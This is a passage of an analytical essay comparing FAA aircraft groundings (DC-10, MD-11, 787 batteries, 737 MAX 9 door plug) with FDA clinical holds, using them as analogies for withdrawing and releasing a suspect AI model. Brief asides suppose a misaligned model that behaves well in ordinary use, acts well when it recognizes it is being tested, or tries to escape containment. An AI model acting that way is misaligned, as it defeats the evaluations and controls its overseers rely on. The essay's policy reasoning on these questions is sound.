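The FAA's one-sentence release condition for the MD-11 allowed an operator to fly an aircraft again after inspecting it and making any necessary corrections by an FAA-approved method. But Boeing still had to develop that method.

The FAA approved Boeing's protocol in early May 2026. FedEx made a test flight on Saturday, May 9 and flew cargo from Memphis to Los Angeles and Miami the next day, according to AirlineGeeks' *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Flights* (2026). The test flight came 182 days after the FAA's first order, but the hold was probably a few days shorter, because FedEx needed time for repairs after the approval. The protocol includes reinforcing a support structure in the pylon. Operators must also now replace the spherical bearings every 4,000 cycles, a schedule that would have put the aircraft that crashed on its sixth set.

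| | DC-10 | MD-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | May 25, 1979 | November 4, 2025 |
| Deaths | 273 | 15 |
| FAA grounds the whole type | June 6, 1979 | November 8, 2025 |
| Source of the damage | A maintenance shortcut | Fatigue in a hidden bearing (suspected) |
| Main remedy | Stop the shortcut and check for cracks | Inspect, repair and regularly replace bearings |
| FAA permission to resume | July 13, 1979 | Early May 2026 |
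| Hold length | 37 days | About 180 days |
| Final NTSB report | December 21, 1979 | None by early December 2026 |

### Why the MD-11 took five times as long

The main reason was probably that the DC-10's damage came from the forklift procedure, which maintenance crews could stop using. Maintenance records also showed which aircraft had been through it. Once inspectors had checked the pylons for cracks, the same damage would not come back unless somebody used the procedure again.

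Records were much less help with the MD-11, because ordinary flying wore out the bearings. The bearings sit deep inside the mount, and mechanics have to remove the engine to examine them properly. Boeing's manual told them to check whether a bearing's ring was sticking out of the lugs, which happens only after the ring has broken. Lee (2026) reported in *Inspections found aft pylon mount bearing failures on 3 other UPS MD-11Fs* that after the crash UPS found displaced rings on three of its 26 other MD-11s, so those three had been flying with broken bearings.

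None of this is necessarily noticeable in flight. A pilot who had flown the aircraft to Baltimore on the morning of the crash told investigators, "It flew perfect." A suspect AI model could likewise behave well in ordinary use until it did something dangerous.

If inspection cannot reliably catch a failing part before it breaks, it is safer to replace the part early, but then someone has to decide how early. Boeing and the FAA had already misjudged the danger once, and they presumably had to be more careful the second time. Boeing had offered a better bearing since 2011, so designing one probably did not cause the delay. The NTSB published its findings about the cracked ring 67 days after the FAA's order, so well over half of the hold came after investigators had publicly identified the likely cause. There is no public calendar of the work like the one for the 737 MAX, so we can't tell how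 much of the remaining time went to testing, repairs and the FAA's review.

Airlines also needed the DC-10 more. The MD-11 made up only 26 of more than 500 aircraft at UPS and 28 of about 700 at FedEx, according to NPR's *Some UPS and FedEx planes are grounded*, and both companies were already phasing it out. An analyst told NPR that Christmas packages might be late if the grounding lasted more than "a week or two". It lasted about 26 weeks, and the companies coped. In 1979, 138 passenger jets were idle at the start of the summer, so Bond was under much more pressure to end the grounding. It may have been shorter partly because the FAA hurried, and the NTSB's later findings give this some support.

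### Flying before the investigators had finished

The NTSB adopted its report on Flight 191 on December 21, 1979, more than five months after U.S. DC-10s had resumed flying. The board confirmed that bad maintenance had cracked the pylon. It also blamed the design, because the pylon's attachments were so easy to damage and because losing a pylon could disable the slats and the stall warning together. McDonnell Douglas had never analyzed how losing a pylon would affect the aircraft's other systems, and the rules did not require it to.

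The FAA had therefore released the DC-10 with a fix for the broken pylon before the NTSB had fully explained why a broken pylon was fatal. The manufacturer later changed the hydraulics, and Boeing told the 2026 hearing that the slats on Flight 2976 had stayed extended after the engine separated, but the aircraft still crashed. In January the NTSB was still studying why it had failed to climb. When FedEx resumed flights, there was no public answer to whether an MD-11 can survive the loss of an engine and pylon, so the case for release depended on keeping the engine attached.

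That is a defensible basis for a release, because the FAA needed only to be confident that it could prevent another accident, while investigators have to explain the whole accident and recommend changes. If the FAA had waited for the final report in 1979, the grounding would have lasted 198 days instead of 37, and the extra time would have added little protection against another forklift crack. Waiting for the final report on the MD-11 would already have taken more than a year. In early December 2026, the NTSB's case page, *UPS Flight 2976 Crash During Takeoff*, still listed only the preliminary report and the January update.

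The order of events in May is harder to defend. The NTSB had scheduled its hearing for May 19 and 20, and FedEx resumed flights nine days before it opened. At the hearing, Todd Martin of the FAA was asked about the lugs, which were supposed to be fail-safe, meaning that if one broke, the other would carry the load. "What the accident proved is that the design failed," he said. The FAA may well have taken this into account when it approved the protocol, but outsiders had no chance to question the evidence before the aircraft flew again. Waiting two more weeks would have cost FedEx very little after a six-month grounding.

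### The case for a permanent ban

In a letter to the FAA on April 24, about two weeks before flights resumed, Louisville's congressman, Morgan McGarvey (2026), urged the agency to ground the MD-11 permanently. He wrote that at least ten MD-11s had been lost in accidents since 1990, and that the type's rate of such losses per departure was the highest of any wide-body jet still flying in the United States. He cited instability on landing, sensitivity to cargo balance, and stress around the pylons. He also argued that airlines were giving the aircraft up anyway.

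The FAA publicly explained very little about why it decided otherwise. It said it had approved Boeing's protocol "after extensive review" and referred further questions to Boeing and the airlines, according to TTNews' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review*. It had published far more about its decision to release the MAX.

The FAA and McGarvey were answering different questions. The FAA had grounded the MD-11 over its pylons, so a convincing repair to the pylons was enough to end the grounding. McGarvey was asking whether the aircraft as a whole was safe enough, and new bearings don't change how it behaves on landing. His point about airlines is weaker, because UPS had said in 2023 that it would start replacing its MD-11s with more efficient jets. Still, the FAA should have addressed the accident rate. It could have argued that better training or operating limits kept the risk acceptable,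 or that the past rate was a poor guide to the present fleet, but its brief statement made neither argument.

In late November 2026 a FedEx MD-11 ran off a runway in Miami. CBS News' *FedEx cargo plane runs off Miami International Airport runway* (2026) reported that neither of the two people on board was injured. The NTSB is investigating, and it is too early to say whether the aircraft's handling contributed.

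### One grounding with two endings

UPS retired its MD-11s in January 2026, more than three months before the FAA approved a way to repair them. The company already planned to replace the old aircraft, and keeping them would have meant leaving them parked for an unknown time and then paying an unknown amount for repairs.

FedEx faced the same uncertainty and waited. Its aircraft returned to service slowly, partly because they were scattered around the country and could not fly to a repair base. UPS had asked at the hearing why operators weren't allowed to make such flights, and a Boeing engineer explained that nobody could have verified whether the lugs were damaged. Vasile (2026) reported in *FedEx* that nearly two months after the release, only four of FedEx's MD-11s were flying, with 25 more to follow and another five recently retired. Most of the 29 were back by September 30, according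 to Reuters' *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026). FedEx plans to retire them all by 2032, a date it set before the crash.

UPS and FedEx together retired 31 MD-11s and kept 29, so the hold of about 180 days applies to fewer than half of their aircraft. The rest never returned to service. After January, a faster FAA decision would have made no difference to UPS.

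## The Boeing 787 batteries and the 737 MAX 9 door plug

When the FAA released the DC-10 and the MD-11, it had a good idea of why their engines had come off. In April 2013 it released the Boeing 787 after a grounding of about three months, even though it didn't know why two of the aircraft's batteries had failed. Investigators never fully explained the failures. In January 2024 the FAA grounded the 737 MAX 9 after a panel blew out of one in flight. Mechanics could check the other aircraft for the fault visually, and the FAA released the type after 18 days. Addressing the causes of the factory's mistake took much longer.

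### Two battery failures in nine days

By January 2013, airlines had been flying the 787 for only 16 months and had 50 in service. On January 7, cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston's Logan airport. A mechanic found two small flames at the battery that starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that generates electricity. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), firefighters needed about 1 hour 40 minutes to get the fire under control.

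On January 16 an All Nippon Airways 787 was climbing over Japan when the pilots got a battery warning and smelled burning. They landed at Takamatsu and evacuated the aircraft using its slides, and four passengers suffered minor injuries. This time the main battery had overheated. It was the same model as the one in Boston but was used for different purposes, including backup power in flight.

That day, both Japanese airlines stopped flying their 787s, and the FAA then grounded the type. Its order allowed an aircraft to fly again once the operator had modified the battery system, or taken other action, using an FAA-approved method. As with the MD-11, no such method existed yet.

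The 787's battery had eight lithium-ion cells packed into a metal case. Both batteries went into thermal runaway, in which a cell produces heat faster than it can lose it. A short circuit inside a cell can start this. Above a certain temperature, the cell's materials react and give off heat, which makes them react faster. Pressure builds until a disc in the cell's wall bursts and vents smoke, gas and flammable liquid. The heat can then push the next cell into runaway. In Boston, the failure spread from one cell to the others, and the temperature in the case passed 500°F, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Later tests showed that the cells could start heating themselves at 144°F, below the maximum operating temperature of 158°F that Boeing had set for the battery.

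Boeing predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. Cells in two batteries vented within the fleet's first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the predicted rate. The prediction relied on data from about 14,000 industrial cells from the same manufacturer, GS Yuasa, none of which had failed. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) criticized the use of a 60% confidence level in the calculation, when 95% is more usual.

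That criticism is fair but explains little of the error. If nothing has failed in T hours, the usual upper limit on the failure rate is −ln(1 − C)/T, where C is the confidence level. Raising C from 60% to 95% multiplies the limit by only 3.3. Most of the error probably came from treating the industrial cells as equivalent to the 787's, which had a somewhat different chemistry and may have operated under harsher conditions.

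Boeing had also assumed that a failure in one cell would not spread. In a 2006 test, GS Yuasa drove a nail through a cell to cause a short circuit, and the neighboring cells got hotter but did not vent. Boeing and the FAA relied on that result when they left a short-circuit test out of the certification program, but the test battery lacked the wire that connects its case to the aircraft's electrical ground. Japanese investigators ran three similar tests after the Takamatsu landing, and the failure spread to other cells only in the two with a ground wire. They concluded that a swelling cell could touch a metal bar in the grounded case, which let about 1,000 amps flow and caused arcs that heated the other cells.

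### A remedy that did not depend on the cause

Boeing listed about 80 possible causes of the battery failures and tried to address them all in a new design, but admitted it might never know the real one, according to IMechE's *Root cause of Boeing battery problems to remain unknown*. The order that allowed the aircraft to fly again, FAA (2013), describes three layers of protection.

The first was meant to make a cell failure less likely. Boeing insulated each cell electrically, improved the drainage inside the case, fitted locking nuts to keep connections from working loose and overheating, and charged the battery over a narrower range of voltages. It also required GS Yuasa to change how it made and tested the batteries.

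If a cell failed anyway, heat-resistant sleeves on the wiring and extra insulation between the cells were meant to stop the failure from spreading. The new installation also left the battery case ungrounded, which removed the path for the arcs that the Japanese tests had produced.

The last layer was there in case the whole battery still overheated. Boeing put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a titanium duct leading out of the aircraft. Pressure from a failing battery would burst a metal disc, letting the smoke, gas and heat out through the duct.

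The FAA approved Boeing's plan on March 12, which was 55 days after the grounding. It approved the finished modification 38 days later, on April 19. By that count the hold lasted 93 days, although the order requiring the modification took effect a week after the approval. Boeing reported more than 100,000 hours of work on the tests and their results, and more than a dozen battery experts helped. Mechanics began installing the new equipment the day the FAA approved it. Ethiopian Airlines flew the first passengers in late April, and United resumed flights in the United States on May 20, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Boeing 787 Dreamliner back in US skies. Battery questions linger*.

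The 737 MAX grounding lasted more than six times as long as the 787's. This is probably partly because engineers could contain a 787 battery failure in a steel enclosure, whereas the MAX repair affected the pilots and several systems. The enclosure's function was much simpler, and Boeing could test it by making a battery fail inside. The FAA estimated that the 787's new equipment would take 112 hours to install and cost about $465,000 per aircraft, including labor.

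The FAA also skipped the usual public comment period before issuing the order, because the order was meant to get the aircraft flying "as soon as possible". Airlines were already preparing to fly when the NTSB held a two-day hearing on the batteries on April 23 and 24, AIN (2013) reported. So the FAA approved the 787's return before the public hearing, as it would 13 years later with the MD-11.

### What the investigators found

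The two final reports on the 787 battery failures came out in the fall of 2014, about a year and a half after the planes were cleared to fly again. Both trace the failures to an internal short circuit, though the Japanese board called this only probable, and neither explains what caused the short circuit.

The heat had destroyed much of the evidence in Boston. The NTSB ruled out overcharging, outside sources of heat and several other explanations, but could only narrow the origin to cell 5 or cell 6. Aviation Week's *Why FAA approved 787 fix without 'root cause' determined* had reported that the trouble started in cell 6, so the origin seemed settled at the time of the release but later became less certain.

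The NTSB found several problems that might have started the Boston fire, but it could not link a particular defect to it. At GS Yuasa's factory, workers flattened the rolled-up layers of each cell by hand, which could leave wrinkles, and welding near open cells threw off tiny pieces of metal. Either can lead to a short circuit. The scanner that checked finished cells could miss such small defects, which GS Yuasa had not realized. In tests of the heaviest electrical load, a poor joint in one cell reached 315°F.

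For Takamatsu, the Japan Transport Safety Board considered three possible causes, which were a deposit of lithium metal, a stray piece of metal, and damage to the thin sheet that separates a cell's layers. It suspected that cold had contributed, because charging a cold battery encourages lithium deposits and all the similar failures had happened in January. But the NTSB had ruled out environmental conditions in Boston. The overheated joint was also a poor explanation for Takamatsu, since the main battery's highest current is only about a sixth of that of the battery that failed in Boston. The two batteries may well have failed for different reasons.

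If the FAA had waited for the NTSB's final report, the 787 grounding would have lasted 674 days instead of 93, and the agency still would not have had a root cause. This is a strong practical argument against requiring a root cause before every release, because a failure sometimes destroys the evidence, and nobody can know at the start whether it has.

### Is it safe to release something nobody understands?

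Mike Sinnett, Boeing's chief engineer for the 787, thought there was no need to know what started a battery fire if the fire could not get out of its enclosure. "Even if we never know root cause, the enclosure keeps the airplane safe," he told reporters in Tokyo, according to Manufacturing.net's *Boeing: New Battery System Ensures 787 Safety*.

James Hall, a former chairman of the NTSB, called the approval "a complete failure of government oversight" in a comment reproduced by SmarterTravel. He was puzzled that the FAA had accommodated Boeing so quickly without knowing the root cause. An unknown cause may act in ways that the designers of a remedy did not anticipate. Boeing had already been wrong about how often the cells would fail and whether a failure would spread, so there was reason to doubt its list of 80 causes.

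The list is much weaker evidence for Boeing's case than the enclosure, because nobody can show that the list is complete. The enclosure has to withstand the worst failure that eight cells can produce, and engineers can measure that without knowing why the first cell failed. The NTSB later recommended a test for new aircraft in which engineers force one cell into thermal runaway, and it noted that Boeing's tests of the new design were consistent with this.

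But Sinnett also said the aircraft would be safe "no matter what happens to the battery", which goes too far. In Japanese and Boeing tests, a switch in the battery tended to open when a cell vented, cutting off the battery's power. An enclosure contains the fire but does not prevent this loss of power. The 787 has six generators, so the loss would matter only if several other things failed at the same time. Still, the Japanese board thought it serious enough to ask the FAA to assess the risk. If cold contributed to the failures, it could also affect both of an aircraft's batteries on the same night, making the loss of both more likely than if the failures were independent.

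The FAA reviewed the 787's permission to fly up to 180 minutes from the nearest suitable airport and decided not to reduce it, according to AIN's *Boeing 787 Closes In On Service Re-entry* (2013). Reducing it for a year or two would have kept the aircraft closer to land as a precaution. Boeing could also have stopped using lithium-ion batteries. Judith Jeevarajan, a NASA battery expert quoted in AIN's *As Boeing 787 Flights Resume, Lithium-ion Battery Technology Still Challenging* (2013), said the chemistry stores a lot of energy for its weight but "is not the safest". Airbus switched to nickel-cadmium batteries in February 2013 for its A350, which had not yet flown. For Boeing, switching would have meant redesigning a system on aircraft that were already grounded and losing money, so the grounding would probably have lasted much longer.

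### The test at Narita

On January 14, 2014, less than nine months after the release, a mechanic on a parked Japan Airlines 787 at Narita airport saw smoke coming from the aircraft. One cell in the main battery had vented. The other seven still had their normal voltage. The enclosure kept the electrolyte out of the cabin, and the duct carried the gas overboard.

This supports Boeing on the main point, since a cell failed and the damage stayed inside the box. The second and third layers worked as intended, but only one cell vented, so the enclosure was not tested near its worst case.

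The first layer had not solved the problem. By then the fleet had flown about 250,000 hours, with two failures in the first 52,000 and one in the roughly 198,000 after that. The rate had apparently fallen from one per 26,000 hours to one per 198,000, which is still about 50 times what Boeing originally predicted. Even that improvement is uncertain, because if the changes had made no difference, there would still be a roughly 11% chance that at least two of the three failures fell in the first 52,000 hours. If the FAA had released the 787 with only the first layer, believing that Boeing had dealt with every likely cause, the Narita failure could have been another fire.

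No regulator grounded the 787 again because of its batteries over the following decade. A parked Ethiopian Airlines 787 caught fire at London's Heathrow airport in July 2013, but British investigators traced the fire to a small lithium battery of a different type, in the emergency radio beacon. The January grounding had not covered that battery, which had no steel enclosure.

Developers could make the same kind of argument for a suspect AI model, that its aims matter less if they keep it in a secure environment and limit what it can do. This is a reasonable approach, but a model, unlike a battery, might try to escape its containment. Forcing a battery cell to fail also shows fairly well what a failing cell will do on an aircraft, whereas a misaligned model might behave well in a test because it recognizes that it is being tested.

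### Four missing bolts

The MAX 9 raised few of these difficulties. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the left side of an Alaska Airlines aircraft as it climbed through about 15,000 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. The aircraft was about two months old. Nobody was sitting in the two seats next to the panel, and the pilots returned to Portland with 177 people on board, several of them slightly injured.

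The panel was a door plug. The MAX 9's fuselage has openings for an extra pair of emergency exits, and Boeing fills them with plugs unless the airline installs enough seats to need the exits. Cabin pressure pushes a plug outward against a row of metal stops. To open it, a mechanic removes four bolts, lifts the plug clear of the stops and tilts it outward. Without the bolts, the plug can work its way up in flight until the stops no longer hold it.

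The FAA grounded 171 MAX 9s the next day and expected each inspection to take four to eight hours. Airlines soon found loose hardware on some of their other jets.

Agreeing on the instructions took longer. Boeing produced a first version within days but had to revise it after receiving comments. The FAA then asked for data from inspections of 40 aircraft before it would approve a final method, which it did on January 24, 18 days into the grounding. Alaska resumed MAX 9 passenger flights on January 26. The new inspection covered the bolts, the tracks that guide the plug and dozens of related parts, and Alaska expected it to take up to 12 hours per aircraft.

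The NTSB did not announce until February 6 that the bolts had been missing, but the FAA relied less on the investigation than it had with the 787. Once mechanics had seen four properly installed bolts in a plug, the reason another plug had lost its bolts mattered little for that aircraft. The older 737-900ER, which has the same kind of plug, had also flown about 11 million hours without a similar accident, which was good evidence that the design worked if workers assembled it correctly.

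### Clearing the aircraft and correcting the factory

The inspection could not show why a new aircraft had left the factory without the bolts. The NTSB worked out most of the explanation from photographs, messages and interviews. The fuselage had arrived at Boeing's plant in Renton, Washington, with damaged rivets beside the plug. In September 2023 workers opened the plug so that a repair crew could reach the rivets, and somebody later closed it without putting the bolts back. Boeing's rules required workers to record the removal, which would have led to an inspection, but nobody recorded it.

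In June 2025, 17 months after the accident, the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not given its workers adequate training, guidance or supervision for removing parts. Only one of the 24 people on the door team had opened a door plug before, and he was on vacation at the time. The NTSB also blamed the FAA for failing to deal with repeated problems in Boeing's record-keeping.

Workers at the factory had left out four bolts and left no record, so the aircraft that the FAA had already released may have had other mistakes where nobody had looked. The inspection cleared only the plugs and the parts around them. But the same factory also built the MAX 8, which kept flying, so grounding aircraft until the factory improved would have meant grounding every recently built 737 for well over a year. That would have been hard to justify for errors that nobody had found, after an accident without deaths.

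The FAA restricted the factory instead. When it approved the inspection method, it also barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAX jets a month. It raised the limit to 42 on October 17, 2025, after 632 days, about 35 times as long as the grounding. The limit held Boeing back less than that length suggests, because the company had slowed its own production lines after the accident, a strike then stopped them for about seven weeks, and output did not reach 38 a month until May 2025. But the FAA could keep the limit in place for as long as it had doubts about the factory, without grounding aircraft that mechanics had already checked.

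There was a similar gap with the 787. In January 2013 the FAA and Boeing began a joint review of how the company designed and built the aircraft, and they reported in March 2014, 11 months after the release. They found the aircraft sound but recommended closer control of suppliers. The NTSB was more critical, noting that neither Boeing nor the FAA had audited GS Yuasa before the two batteries failed. When the NTSB visited the factory after flights had resumed, shifts had gone from eight hours to 12 to meet demand for new batteries. Workers are more likely to miss defects on long shifts, so the release had, if anything, made one of the suspected causes worse.

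Like Boeing after the door plug failure, an AI developer that withdraws a misaligned model has a problem with how it makes its products. Whatever in its training process misaligned the first model may also misalign the replacement, and checking the replacement for the same symptoms would not rule that out.

A design change can make a product's safety depend less on factory work. Boeing has been working on a change to the door plug to ensure that workers close it completely. In 2025 the NTSB asked the FAA to require the change on aircraft already in service once the FAA had certified the design.

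## FDA clinical holds: the rules and the typical length

When the FDA puts a drug trial on hold, it has 30 days to reply once the company has answered all of its objections. The FAA had no such deadline for deciding whether a grounded aircraft could fly again. But the FDA's deadline applies only to its own review. The company can take as long as it needs to find an answer, and some companies never find one, so a hold has no maximum length. In one group of cancer-drug trials that the FDA stopped over side effects, the median hold was 74 days, twice as long as the DC-10's grounding and somewhat shorter than the 787's.

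### Why the FDA stops a trial

A company must file an investigational new drug application (IND) before it tests a new drug in people. The trial can start 30 days later unless the FDA places it on hold. A hold can stop a trial before anyone has taken the drug or interrupt one that is already running.

The main ground for a hold is an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury to participants. The FDA's rules also allow a hold if the agency has too little information to judge the risk, if the doctors running the trial are unqualified, or if the document that tells them about the drug is misleading. The agency can also put a later trial, which tests whether a drug works, on hold if its design is clearly deficient.

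The FDA can stop a trial because it lacks information, whereas the FAA treated a lack of information as a reason to wait before grounding the 737 MAX after its second crash. The FDA's approach makes sense for a drug not yet shown to work, since most patients lose little by waiting, but it makes less sense for patients who have no other treatment and are getting worse.

A full hold stops every trial under the company's application. A partial hold stops only some of those trials, or part of one, according to the FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), the manual for the center that reviews most drugs. For example, the FDA might bar new participants but let those already enrolled keep taking the drug. Under a full hold, enrolled participants normally have to stop taking it, unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

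Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA tries to settle a problem with the company before ordering a hold, so many easy problems presumably never become holds. FDA's *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2023), the procedure for gene therapies, vaccines and other biological products, also lets the agency skip this step if a company has already stopped its own trial for safety reasons and is investigating. In those cases the order comes after the trial has stopped, so counting from the order understates how long the trial was stopped.

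### The 30-day clock

After the FDA has ordered a hold, the process has four steps:

1. The FDA sends the company a letter within 30 days, explaining its reasons and what the company must do about them.
2. The company prepares what the FDA calls a complete response, which has to address every deficiency in the letter. There is no deadline for this.
3. The FDA checks whether the response really is complete. If it isn't, the 30-day clock doesn't start. The drug center has 14 days to tell the company so, and the biologics center has 30.
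4. If the response is complete, the FDA has 30 days to lift the hold, reduce it to a partial one or continue it.

A complete response has to address every deficiency but may not resolve them all. The FDA may find some answers unconvincing, or discover a new problem while reading them, and then the company has to submit another response. A hold that takes three complete responses could include up to 90 days of FDA review, plus the time the company spends on each one.

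The letter is still an advantage for the company. Within a month of a hold, a drug company should have a full list of what it has to fix, whereas Boeing had no such list when the FAA grounded the MAX. But the list may contain a question nobody can answer yet, such as whether the drug caused a patient's cancer.

If a hold lasts a year and the company submits one complete response, the FDA's 30-day review accounts for at most about 8% of that time. The deadline keeps a busy regulator from delaying a trial indefinitely, but it doesn't speed up the company's experiments. A similar deadline would probably do little to clear a suspect AI model sooner, because reviewing the developer's response should be quick compared with finding out whether the model is misaligned.

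The other deadline, the 30 days for reviewing a new application, may cause some holds. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, complained in Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) that the agency may start asking questions on day 29. Skeptics suspect it does this to buy time. After several rounds of questions, Scheineson said, "some trials never go off clinical hold". Peter Marks, who then ran the biologics center, attributed its holds to the growing number of trials, inexperienced companies and applications that lacked key information. But he also cited his staff's workload, which comes close to conceding that the agency needs to buy time.

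A company that disagrees with a hold can ask the FDA to reconsider, or it can sue. Regenxbio, a gene-therapy company, sued in November 2019 over holds on an eye treatment, arguing that the FDA had not given a reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the hold in January 2020, though it isn't clear that the lawsuit made any difference.

### How long holds last

*Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development* (Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues, 2022) has the best figures on length. It covers 39 holds on cancer drugs that were made public between 2016 and 2021. The 29 holds for toxicity took a median of 74 days to resolve, and the seven concerning manufacturing took a median of 108 days. The other three had various reasons.

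Seventy-four days is quick, because if the FDA used its full 30 days to send the letter and another 30 to review the answer, the company had only 14 days in between. Either the FDA was faster than that or companies started work before the letter arrived, and probably both. The companies in the quicker half of these cases must have had little time for new laboratory or animal studies. They more likely reanalyzed the data they had and proposed a lower dose, closer monitoring or stricter rules about who could take part.

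Manufacturing holds may take longer because the company has to change how it makes the drug, then produce and test a new batch. But the median of seven holds is the length of the fourth-longest, so the difference between 74 and 108 days could easily be chance. Cancer trials may also be a poor guide to other trials, because doctors and patients accept worse side effects from a cancer drug than from an eczema cream.

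A bigger problem is that the median may leave out holds that never ended. If the FDA never lifted a quarter of the toxicity holds and the 74-day median covers only the rest, a company with a new toxicity hold had a 37.5% chance of resuming within 74 days, rather than 50%.

Individual cases vary a great deal. These come from Pink Sheet and from BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'clinical hold'*, a running list of the trade publication's stories:

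| Drug and company | Disease | Hold began | Outcome | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevidys (Sarepta) | Duchenne muscular dystrophy | June 2018 | Lifted | 2 months |
| IkT-148009 (Inhibikase) | Parkinson's disease | November 2022 | Lifted | 2 months |
| IkT-148009 (Inhibikase) | Multiple system atrophy | November 2022 | Lifted | 4 months |
| Magrolimab (Gilead) | Blood cancers | January 2022 (partial) | Lifted | 3 months |
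| BMF-219 (Biomea Fusion) | Diabetes | June 2024 | Lifted | Under 4 months |
| AT845 (Astellas) | Pompe disease | June 2022 | Lifted | 7 months |
| Lovo-cel (bluebird bio) | Sickle cell disease | December 2021 (partial) | Lifted | 12 months |
| Zelnecirnon (Rapt) | Eczema and asthma | February 2024 | Company gave up in November 2024 | None |

The FDA put Inhibikase's drug on hold for two diseases in the same month, and one hold lasted about twice as long as the other. So the length of a hold can depend on which patients would take the drug. The holds on three gene therapies, Elevidys, AT845 and lovo-cel, lasted two, seven and 12 months respectively. Three cases are too few to give a typical length for gene therapies, but they suggest that 74 days would be an optimistic guess.

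### The holds that nobody hears about

The FDA's drug center imposed 380 holds in the 2022 fiscal year, 259 of them full and 121 partial, according to Pink Sheet. That was the most in 12 years and nearly twice the 198 it imposed in 2012. The biologics center imposed 115 in calendar 2022, 70 of them on cell and gene therapies, and another 65 by the summer of 2023.

The center's holds on cell and gene therapies fell from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022, although companies were running more trials of such treatments. Yet in March 2023 two members of Congress wrote to Marks about a reported increase in holds at the center. They also thought that discussions could have settled some cases without a hold. This is harder to check, because outsiders generally learn about a hold only if the company announces it.

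Most holds apparently go unannounced. The drug center imposed 234 holds in 2018, and the 147 on cell and gene therapies bring the total to 381. If only a tenth of those had concerned early cancer drugs, there would have been 38 in one year, about as many as Snyder and colleagues found in six years. Some of the difference comes from holds on trials that had not started, where no patient had been harmed and there was little to report.

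Holds that become public also seem to have different causes from the rest. *Responding to a Clinical Hold*, a National Institutes of Health guide for companies, cites FDA research in which product quality was the most common reason for a hold. Manufacturing accounted for only seven of the 39 public cancer holds.

Investors are probably much of the reason. Snyder and colleagues found that a toxicity hold reduced the market value of a small or medium-sized biotech company by a median of 15%, while the median for large companies was zero. A small company with one promising drug can hardly avoid announcing a hold on it, but a large company may reasonably decide that a hold on one of its many early drugs is too minor to announce. A university researcher running a trial has no shareholders to inform.

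This could bias the 74-day figure in either direction. A company can sometimes settle a minor hold before its next report to investors, so the shortest holds may be the most likely to go unannounced, which would make the typical hold look too long. But companies also drop drugs quietly, and missing those holds would make the typical hold look too short. Small companies add to the uncertainty because they have fewer people to do the work but are in more of a hurry, since they may run out of money.

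### One tumor and two gene therapies

On January 28, 2026, Regenxbio (2026) announced that the FDA had put two of the company's gene therapies on hold, RGX-111 for Hurler syndrome and RGX-121 for Hunter syndrome. In both diseases, children inherit a faulty gene for an enzyme that breaks down certain large sugar molecules, so the molecules build up in the body and can damage the brain. Each therapy is a single dose of a modified virus that carries a working copy of the gene into the brain and spinal cord.

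A routine scan had found a brain tumor in a five-year-old who had no symptoms and had received RGX-111 four years earlier. After surgeons removed the tumor, a preliminary genetic analysis found that DNA from the therapy had inserted into the child's DNA, and that PLAG1, a gene that can promote cancer, was overactive. The therapy could plausibly have caused the tumor this way, but PLAG1 is also prone to rearrangements, so there could be another explanation. Regenxbio said nobody had established the cause.

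None of the nine other children who had received RGX-111 had a tumor, and neither did any of the 32 who had received RGX-121. The company's chief executive, Curran Simpson, was "surprised" that the FDA had also stopped RGX-121. The FDA reasoned that the two products and their patients were similar and shared the risk. The FAA had used much the same reasoning two months earlier, when it extended the MD-11 grounding to the DC-10 because the two planes had similar pylons.

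The FDA had the better argument, because 32 tumor-free patients are weak evidence about a rare cancer. If RGX-121 caused a tumor in one child out of every 50, the chance of seeing none among 32 children would still be 52% (0.98 to the power of 32). Some tumors might also take years to appear. The 32 cases are evidence against a very high risk, since at a rate of one in ten the chance of seeing no tumors would be only about 3%.

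Simpson's better point was that "continued delay means continued neurodevelopmental decline in boys with MPS II" (Hunter syndrome). UPS could move its packages on other aircraft while its MD-11s were grounded. Standard treatment is a much weaker substitute when it comes to the brain damage in Hunter syndrome, and a boy who loses abilities during a hold may not get them back.

The FDA was also close to deciding whether to approve RGX-121 for sale. It rejected the therapy on February 7 because it was not convinced that RGX-121 worked, as Practical Neurology's *FDA Rejects Application for Gene Therapy for Hunter Syndrome* (2026) reported. This decision was separate from the hold, so the company could not have sold the therapy even if it had answered every question about the tumor right away.

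The FDA reduced the hold on RGX-121 to a partial hold and then lifted it. Regenxbio (2026) reported the release on May 14 but did not say when it happened, so the hold lasted at most about 106 days from the January announcement. Neither that report nor the company's next quarterly results, in August, mentioned an end to the hold on RGX-111, the therapy given to the child with the tumor.

For a few months RGX-121 seemed to be on its way to approval. In June Regenxbio said FDA staff had dropped the idea that the therapy might need a new placebo-controlled trial. The agency was then reversing several rejections made while Marty Makary ran it, according to *Regenxbio to resubmit gene therapy as FDA backtracks on another drug rejection* (Gardner, 2026). On August 6 the company still planned to reapply for approval by the end of September (Regenxbio, 2026).

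On August 24, Regenxbio announced a second hold on RGX-121. After the first hold, it had started scanning participants' spines as well as their brains. The scans found small nodules or cysts on the spines of five participants, but no growths in the brain. All five had received the therapy about three to six years earlier. *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy* (Alvarado, 2026) reported that they had no symptoms and were doing well, and that the growths were "likely" benign.

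The first hold was useful because it led to the scans, even though it ended without settling whether the therapy causes tumors. But the FDA let the trials resume before it knew what the new scans would show. All the children to be scanned had already received their single dose, so the company could have finished scanning them while the hold stayed in place, which might have taken about three more months. That is a substantial delay for a boy with Hunter syndrome, but his parents would also want to know about the growths before agreeing to an irreversible treatment.

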